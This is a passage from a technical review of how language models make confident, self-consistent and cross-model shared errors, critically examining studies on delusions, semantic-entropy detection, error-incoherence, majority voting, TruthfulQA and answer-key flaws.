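Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, treat confident errors as a separate category. They call these errors delusions, after the psychiatric term for false beliefs held with extraordinary conviction. They calculate a model's average confidence in its correct answers to a set of questions, then count any wrong answer with higher confidence than that average as a delusion.

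They measured confidence in five ways, and the choice of measure greatly affected the results. The table shows what share of each model's wrong answers counted as delusions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| How confidence was measured | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 25.5% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement between several samples | 20.1% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
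| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 35.3% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 62.0% | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| Percentage stated afterwards | 69.1% | 76.7% | 28.1% |

The largest of these models made fewer errors, but the share of errors that were delusions didn't consistently fall with model size. Averaging several measures often lowered the rate. For Qwen2.5-72B, combining the "True" judgement with agreement between samples gave a rate of 33.5%.

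Because the threshold is an average, many correct answers also exceed it. If a model were equally confident in its right and wrong answers, around half of its errors might count as delusions, or more if most of its confidence scores were bunched near the top. A high rate may therefore just mean that the confidence measure is uninformative. The definition can also miss the clearest cases. The leap-year rule-follower states 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so none of its errors exceeds the average and none counts as a delusion.

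To study where delusions come from, Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional entities and mixed in wrong answers. Delusions increased faster when the wrong answers to a question agreed than when they differed. Some delusions appeared even without false training data. On average, each of these had 27 similar questions in the training set that shared its wrong answer, which suggests that the model had carried over an answer that was correct for those questions.

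Delusions were also more persistent than other errors. When the researchers showed models their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider, the models kept delusions more often than other errors. When allowed to say "I don't know", Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 4.3% of the questions on which it had a delusion, compared with 18.8% of those it had got wrong with less confidence. A much more cautious prompt raised the figures to 40.3% and 69.7%. Fine-tuning the model to decline questions it had got wrong narrowed the gap but did not close it.

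Delusions in psychiatry resist contrary evidence, but the models' delusions mostly did not. When Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each question, delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Other errors fell by a similar proportion, from 21.5% to 6.9%.

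## Repeated sampling: whether a system gives the same wrong answer again

An evaluator can measure a system's confidence without asking for it, by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree. Many tools for detecting errors work this way, on the assumption that a system's answers will vary when it doesn't know the right one. The assumption fails for the leap-year rule-follower, which gives the same wrong answer about 1900 every time.

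### Errors that survive fifteen samples

*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how common self-consistent errors are in language models. It classes an error as self-consistent if all 15 random samples match the greedy answer in meaning, as "Paris" matches "It is Paris", and as inconsistent otherwise.

The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

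The total can stay stable even if large and small models get different questions wrong. If a larger model puts more probability on its most likely answer, some errors that used to vary between samples will become self-consistent while others disappear. An error that a model makes in 95% of samples has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15, and an error it makes in 99% of samples has an 86% chance.

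### Why detectors miss them

The researchers then tested several kinds of error detector and scored each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same ranking score that Orgad and colleagues used for their probes. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

One of the detectors, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, then

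$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms) when ten answers split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, and zero when all ten have the same meaning. The detector treats high entropy as a sign of error.

The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
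|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. All the samples of such an error share one meaning, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. The error can never score as more suspect than a right answer and can at best tie with it, which limits the AUROC to 0.5. Two of the eight AUROC scores were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the detector drew fresh samples.

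The other detectors' results are more informative because those detectors don't rely on agreement between samples. Token probabilities did little better than chance, but the probes did much better. A model's activations therefore carry some information about whether an answer is wrong, even when the model repeats that answer in every sample.

The researchers improved detection further by giving the answer to a second model, training a probe on that model's activations, and combining the two probes' scores. This raised the range for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When Llama-3.1-70B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, its probe alone scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879, so the answering model's own activations added almost nothing. The method relies on the two models making different errors.

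*Too Consistent to Detect* does not establish what causes these errors, but suggests that they may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that models acquire during fine-tuning.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded measure instead of the yes-or-no result of a 15-sample test. It adapts a standard statistical method that splits error into bias and variance to study whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

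For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Let $y$ be the right answer, $f$ a sampled answer and $\bar f$ the average of all the samples. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is constant and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation.

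Suppose a question has four options, the right answer is A, and a model picks B, C and D equally often. Every answer has a squared error of 2, because it has a 0 where the 1 should be and a 1 where a 0 should be. The average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the squared bias is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. The remaining 2/3, a third of the error, is variance.

| The model's answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers coincide |
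|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1 |

By this measure the leap-year rule-follower has an error-incoherence of 0 and the guesser 0.5, so an evaluator could tell them apart without knowing the rule. One drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that a model that alternates between A and B makes only one kind of mistake but scores as more incoherent than a model that scatters its answers over every wrong option. If the alternating model improves from 50% to 90% right, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its wrong answer is still always B. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence.

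They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Their main results use a version of the split based on logarithms, but they report that the squared-error version behaves similarly.

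Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on all these tasks. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the samples for each GPQA question were also split at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with model size, and that trend was noisy.

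Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their calculations assume that the answer keys are correct. If a key is wrong and a model gives the true answer every time, the calculations count its answers as a perfectly consistent error.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, which is a much cleaner comparison than one between two different models because the parameters stay the same. He tested Qwen3 at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added four other models to check whether the pattern was wider. The models answered 1,171 problems eight times each, giving 74,944 samples.

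The study's measure ignores right answers. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If six wrong answers split four to two, the chance is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
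|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors in the two conditions came from different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems the model got wrong at least twice in both conditions. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, with a median increase of 0.124.

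Most of these increases are uncertain individually. Only three of the nine have intervals that clearly exclude zero, although the paper's text gives the number as four. The evidence is their shared direction, but all nine come from only two sets of model parameters.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found that wrong answers were similarly concentrated. They sampled each question 20 times and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. On many of these, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Wrong answers were more concentrated in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

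Their selection of questions exaggerates the effect, though. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a ten-option question and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong options. The right answer will usually be the most common one, and the analysis then leaves the question out. Althoubi's index doesn't have this problem.

Shen and Yao also asked models to answer first without reasoning and then with it. The models often repeated their first mistake. When Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 62% on MuSR. For an 80-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32% and 59%. MuSR's questions have fewer options, so two wrong answers are more likely to match by chance.

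### How far the two findings conflict

Error-incoherence and the collision index measure different things, and both can rise together. If a model gets a question wrong with probability $e$, and two of its wrong answers coincide with probability $C$, the squared-error split gives

$$\text{error-incoherence} = 1 - \frac{e(1+C)}{2}.$$

Suppose a model without reasoning is wrong 60% of the time, and its wrong answers match each other 60% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.52. With reasoning, it is wrong 30% of the time, and its wrong answers match 75% of the time. Its error-incoherence rises to 0.74 because it is right more often, even though its wrong answers match more often than before.

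That can't explain the difference between longer and shorter reasoning on the same questions, because accuracy hardly differed. Wrong answers to the same question may vary more when the reasoning is long, or the errors may be spread over more questions. A model that is always right on one question and always gives the same wrong answer to another has an error-incoherence of 0. If it is right half the time on both, with one fixed wrong answer to each, its accuracy is still 50% but its error-incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues don't report how often wrong answers coincide, so their results can't separate these two possibilities.

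Another difference is that Althoubi switches reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer and shorter reasoning in models that already reason. Switching reasoning on could make wrong answers more alike even if unusually long reasoning makes them less alike. Ghosal and colleagues, whom Althoubi cites, found that forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate, which fits this account. But when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that the question is hard for the model, and not only a cause of variation.

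The collision index is the more useful of the two for finding misconceptions, because it shows whether a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer even on questions it sometimes gets right. Neither measure shows why the model repeats that answer. Althoubi describes work by Ding in which shuffling the order of the options cut the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list.

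### When voting helps

The most common answer among several samples is right only if the right answer beats the most popular wrong one. Shen and Yao express this as a margin. If a model is right with probability $p$, and a share $\kappa$ of its wrong answers falls on the most popular one, the margin is

$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1-p).$$

A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the wrong answer B has a margin of −0.2, so more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. If it spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers, the margin is +0.2 and more samples help. Sampling the same model again changes neither $p$ nor $\kappa$.

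Reasoning raises both, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancel. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, so a majority vote could be wrong on fewer problems. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

Giving more weight to confident answers didn't improve on a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a high token probability for the final answer lowered the answer's score in a formula that combined six signals. High probability may not be a bad sign by itself, because the formula also accounted for the other five signals.

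Models are also poor at choosing between their own answers. Shen and Yao collected cases in which Qwen3-8B reached one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end, then asked it to choose between them. It picked the later answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it never picked that answer on MuSR and did so 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 18 such cases on MuSR and 15 on MMLU-Pro. When the model chose wrongly, it gave its choice a token probability of almost 100%.

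Other models settled these disagreements better than new samples from the same model did. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a test that requires combining several facts, a panel of three different models answered 54% of the disputed questions correctly, while three new samples from Qwen3-8B got 19%. The gap on MuSR was smaller, at 56% to 51%. The panel included the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so some of its advantage may come from greater ability rather than from making different errors.

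### A red herring in an economics exam

A researcher can also create errors on purpose and see whether they repeat. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically of about 37 words. The models answered each version with and without a request for an explanation, five times in each condition at temperature zero, which gave 45,402 gradable responses.

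The red herring cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to 46.4%. When the models had to explain their answers, it barely affected whether the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. A reader who checked only for internal consistency would therefore miss most of these errors.

Akimitsu also scored how often the answer changed over the five attempts. Even at temperature zero, it changed an average of about 0.65 times per set of five. The red herring lowered the consistency score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without reasoning settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. This seems to contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors.

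But the differences are small, and the score doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. A fall of 0.015 means one extra change in about 13 sets of five answers. Accuracy alone could produce the pattern. If a model has only one wrong answer to a problem, it switches most often when it is right about half the time. The red herring lowered the reasoning models' accuracy from 66.5% to 55.1%, which is closer to half, and lowered the accuracy of the five models without a reasoning mode from 44.3% to 30.4%, which is further from half. These are averages over many problems, so the argument is rough, but it matches the direction of the change in both groups. Calculating the collision index for the wrong answers alone would be a better test.

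The title's claim about confidence is also weaker than it sounds. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated problems with the red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.071). They didn't state how confident they were in their answers.

### MortarBench: do repeated errors show false beliefs?

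On the control versions of the economics problems, models got all ten attempts wrong in about a fifth of model-problem pairs. Some problems are too hard for some models, so such persistent failure does not by itself show a false belief.

The same issue affects a stronger claim by Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *MortarBench*, a benchmark for AI systems that help mortgage lenders check applications. It has 47 questions, such as which deposits on a bank statement count as large. For each question and type of answer, a program generates two sets of fictional documents, so a model answers the same question twice with different details.

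Toles and colleagues calculated how much an error on one version raises the chance of an error on the other:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong})}{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first right})}.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the errors are unrelated.

| Model | Error rate | Second wrong after a first error | Second wrong after a right answer | Risk ratio |
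|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

The paper concludes that "the overwhelming majority of errors stem from false beliefs" rather than from random variation. The ratios rule out errors that fall at random across all the questions, but differences in difficulty between questions could also explain them.

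A model with no false beliefs could have almost the same risk ratio as Gemini. Suppose a quarter of the questions are hard for the model, and it gets each of those wrong 85% of the time. It gets each of the others wrong 3% of the time, and every attempt is independent. After one error, its chance of another on the same question is 77%, compared with 7% after a right answer, so the risk ratio is 11. The ratio is high because a first error shows that the question is probably a hard one.

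Such a model could give a different wrong answer each time. More than half of MortarBench's test cases ask for a list of transactions, and a list can be wrong in many ways. On a yes/no question, guessing fails only half the time, so an error rate well above 50% would suggest a systematic error. Toles and colleagues don't give separate ratios for the two types of question. They also don't report whether a model made the same mistake on both versions, as we would expect if it held a false belief.

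The paper gives better evidence elsewhere. It examines Gemini's reasoning for 36 wrong answers about transactions and attributes eight to missing domain knowledge, including an assumption that all wire transfers are international. This assumption is a specific faulty rule, so an evaluator could test for it by adding domestic wire transfers to new statements and checking whether the model calls them foreign.

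Toles and colleagues ran a similar test with names. They added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked Gemini which deposits could be of foreign origin. It picked none of the ten deposits with English names, but all 30 with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When they wrote the same names in Latin letters, it picked none of the Arabic or Hindi ones and seven of the ten Chinese ones. The phrase "could be" can be read broadly, but it was the same for every name. Here a single feature of the input predicts which deposits the model will pick, whereas a risk ratio predicts only that the model will fail again on the same question.

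The experiment also gives some evidence about confidence. In another version, the models rated each transaction from 1 to 5, with 5 reserved for choices that needed "no assumptions whatsoever", and the program kept only those rated 5. Gemini still picked 16 of the 30 names in non-Latin scripts.

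## Shared errors: different systems giving the same wrong answer

Gemini's errors about foreign names came from a single model. When models from several companies make the same mistake, it probably comes from something they have in common. They may have learned a falsehood that appears often in their training text, or one developer may have built on another's model. The question may include a wrong option that attracts almost anyone who doesn't know the answer. The models may also be right and the answer key wrong. An evaluator who sees only that the answers match can't tell which of these causes is responsible.

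### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure how often models repeat falsehoods from human writing. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. For example, a model may claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because people often write this. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is actually 152,643, is not an imitative falsehood, and a model that had learned more from the same text would make such errors less often.

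TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried each several times on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not try on the model.

The best model, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a 250-question subset truthfully. "No comment" counted as truthful, so evasive answers could raise these scores. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

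Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a larger model reproduces its training text more closely, including any superstitions in it.

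Two features of the test could also have produced the trend. First, small models got credit for vague answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which gave no credit for vagueness, although no model did significantly better than guessing on it. Second, the filtering removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right, which lowered its score. But the trend also appeared in other model families, which weren't used for the filtering. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception, so the phrasing alone doesn't explain their failures.

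The trend applied to models that had mostly learned by imitating text. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The newer models scored better, but still well below the person. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) included it among ten tests of 38 models.

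A high score is harder to interpret now than in 2021, because the questions and answers have been public since then and a newer model may have seen them in training. Two outsiders who checked samples of the questions for Lin and colleagues disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, partly because of their own mistakes. Differences between models that score above about 93% may therefore be due to the answer key as much as to the models.

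### How often two models choose the same wrong option

TruthfulQA grades each model separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models make the same mistakes, using answers recorded on two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. Including right answers would have made two accurate models look alike simply because both were right.

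The last three rows of the table come from a regression that estimates how a pair's characteristics affect its agreement.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Agreement expected if models pick wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Estimate for two models of average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
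| Estimate for two models one standard deviation above average | 74% | 45% |
| Increase if one company made both | 2 points | 7 points |

On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. A shared origin may also explain some extreme cases. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. For comparison, two Llama models, one of which probably derives from the other, agreed on 97%.

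Models from different companies also agreed far more often than random choice would predict, but random choice is a weak baseline. Suppose every model that gets a four-option question wrong has a 75% chance of picking the same tempting wrong option, and otherwise picks one of the other two wrong options at random. When both were wrong, two such models would agree 59% of the time, close to the Helm average, even if they had nothing else in common.

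A model can favor a wrong option without holding any false belief about the subject. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they were about, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose one particular wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and left only the options, it still strongly preferred the same answer for one of the three. An evaluator who measured confidence by repeated sampling would have recorded near-certainty about a question the model had not been shown.

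Tieman and Markou tried to allow for wrong options that many models choose. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers would match by chance, then measured excess agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). The average was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose answers were least similar. They also used a compression program to measure how many patterns of wording two models shared. Excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, which suggests that models with more in common give the same wrong answer more often.

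However, their measure combines how often both models fail on a question with how often their wrong answers then match. The expected rate of joint failure appears to use each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder for all models. Their estimate of how often wrong answers match is an average over pairs of models. A typical pair can't exceed that average by much, so most of the 0.14 probably comes from models failing on the same hard questions.

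### When the answer key is wrong

Bradley also looked at the answers of 37 models to about 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options on these questions, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

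On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley thinks such questions are exceptional and most of the key is sound. Still, when nearly every model chooses the same supposedly wrong answer, an evaluator should check the key before concluding that the models share a misconception.

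Faulty answer keys could also help explain why more accurate models agree more on their errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and two models always agree on those because both give the true answer. On their real mistakes, they agree half the time. If the key marks both wrong on 40% of all questions, their measured agreement is 54%. For a stronger pair that it marks wrong on only 10%, measured agreement rises to 65%, because faulty questions make up a larger share of those marked wrong. Questions with tempting wrong options could have a similar effect if they are the last ones that strong models still get wrong. The regression by Kim and colleagues doesn't separate these explanations from a real convergence in what models have learned.

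Evaluators sometimes use a strong model instead of an answer key to grade other models, and a model's score rises when it shares the judge's errors. Suppose the judge would get 85% of the questions right, and the model it grades gets 70% right. The model also misses all of the 15% that the judge would miss, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of those. The judge marks these matching errors correct, so the model scores 79% instead of 70%. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company or family. Judges also lowered the scores of models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

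### Colombian law: what a vote of 15 models can fix

If different models made different mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by having 15 models answer 305 four-option questions without internet access. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while the most common answer among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time.

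The paper concludes that majority voting "does not help", but this depends on the comparison. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone without an answer key can't tell which model is best, so they would do better to take the vote than to pick a model at random. Still, the vote fell far short of the roughly 98% accuracy that a majority would reach if each model had an independent 75% chance of being right on every question.

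Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to models making the same mistakes. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. Under the margin that Shen and Yao used for repeated samples, errors this concentrated mean that about 47% of the models must be right for the correct option to win a vote. If wrong answers were spread evenly over three wrong options, just over 25% would be enough.

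The paper gives no baseline for the 87%, and the figure is hard to interpret without one. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two models fail and choose at random among the three wrong options. It also can't be compared directly with the 60% agreement on Helm, which is measured over pairs of models. If 87% of a large group chose one wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two randomly picked members would agree about 77% of the time.

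At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is close to what random guessing would produce. If 15 people guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the models collectively "know" the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way and add that no vote can recover those answers.

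Manrique and colleagues also describe the models' errors as shared misconceptions, but they give other causes in their review of the hardest questions. All 15 models failed on five questions. The correct answer was "both" for one and "none" for another, and models tended to pick a concrete option instead. A third was about a document that the prompt didn't include. The researchers classed one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These are the most extreme cases, so false beliefs about Colombian law may still explain many of the more ordinary errors.

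The models' similarity to one another is also hard to interpret. When the researchers grouped models by how often they chose the same option, Claude Opus 4.5 fell closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that capability matters more than who made the model. But unlike the comparison by Kim and colleagues, this one includes right answers. Opus answered 86.9% of the questions correctly and Gemini 90.5%, so they must agree on at least 77% of them whether or not their errors are alike.

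### Fourteen systems that fail in the same situations

Different systems can also make the same errors when choosing actions. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied "System One" models, which pick an AI agent's next action from a list in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. They also studied ordinary language models made to choose in the same way. The tests covered 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. In each, a system had to choose the next action and answer separate factual questions, such as where the agent was and what it was holding.

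Of the 17 fast systems tested, 14 chose a correct action more than half the time. In 141 situations, all 14 answered every factual question correctly and still chose a wrong action. To check whether this could be chance, Li and colleagues shuffled each system's errors of this kind among situations of the same type and difficulty level. After the shuffling, there was no situation in which all 14 failed. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 40% of the 141 situations, compared with 88% overall.

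The result shows that many systems fail in the same situations, but it doesn't show that they share a wrong rule. Li and colleagues counted whether each system failed, not whether all 14 chose the same wrong action. The shuffling also ignores possible differences in difficulty between situations of the same type. Many of the systems are also related. Seven are Qwen3.8-27B or systems built on it, three use Gemma 4 models, and two use versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

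Some of the 141 failures may not be real errors. In the three simulators, Li and colleagues replayed every decision marked wrong and found that 5–42% of them, depending on the system and simulator, were as good as the official answer. They don't report how many of the 141 situations this affects.

Another of their experiments shows that systems can fail in similar situations for different reasons. The researchers generated situations in which an agent must go down a list of rules and apply the first one whose condition holds, and they asked the systems factual questions covering everything needed to decide. One system, JEV, often skipped the correct rule for a later one whose condition also held. Another, Clef, mostly acted on true facts that had nothing to do with the rules. Removing those facts raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points but JEV's by only 8. An evaluator who saw only that both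 systems had read the facts and acted wrongly would have missed this difference.

### Why some studies find little overlap

Other research suggests that models mostly make different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reported that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred in another, and work on errors that models make despite knowing the answer has also found little overlap.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues because the percentages have different denominators. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of one model's errors, and the second model may answer many of those questions correctly. Suppose the second model gets 30% of them wrong and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Then 18% of the first model's errors recur in the second. If only half of those are stable enough to count as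 self-consistent, the figure falls to 9%, although the models still agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

The answer format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer by chance. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, while a model that misnames a film's director could give any of thousands of names. Rescaling agreement so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is complete agreement accounts for this. The Helm figure then goes from 60% to 0.40 and the Hugging Face figure from 42% to 0.34, so most of the gap between the two leaderboards comes from the number of options. Open-ended questions have no such simple chance level.

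Forecasts need another measure of shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

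That correlation exaggerates how much the models share, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two forecasters state random, unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes are yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a more useful finding than the correlation. Spiro suggests that models inherited such biases from human writing. His evidence is that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release, but five areas are too few to establish this.

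Model size and accuracy may also affect how many errors models share. On both leaderboards, more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, so a finding of low overlap between two small models may not apply to the strongest ones. But part of that trend could come from errors in the answer keys and from tempting wrong options.

Most of these comparisons also leave out confidence. Kim and colleagues count two models as agreeing on a wrong answer whether each gave it a probability of 40% or 99%. They cite a measure by Goel and colleagues that uses the probabilities, which would help to distinguish shared errors made with high confidence from matching weak guesses.

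Any two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so two systems that both call 1900 a leap year may not share a misconception. To show that they do, an evaluator would need to ask related questions, such as whether other century years are leap years. An open-ended question, such as how many days February had in 1900, would test whether the error depends on the answer options offered.

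## WACK and HACK: wrong answers to questions the model can answer

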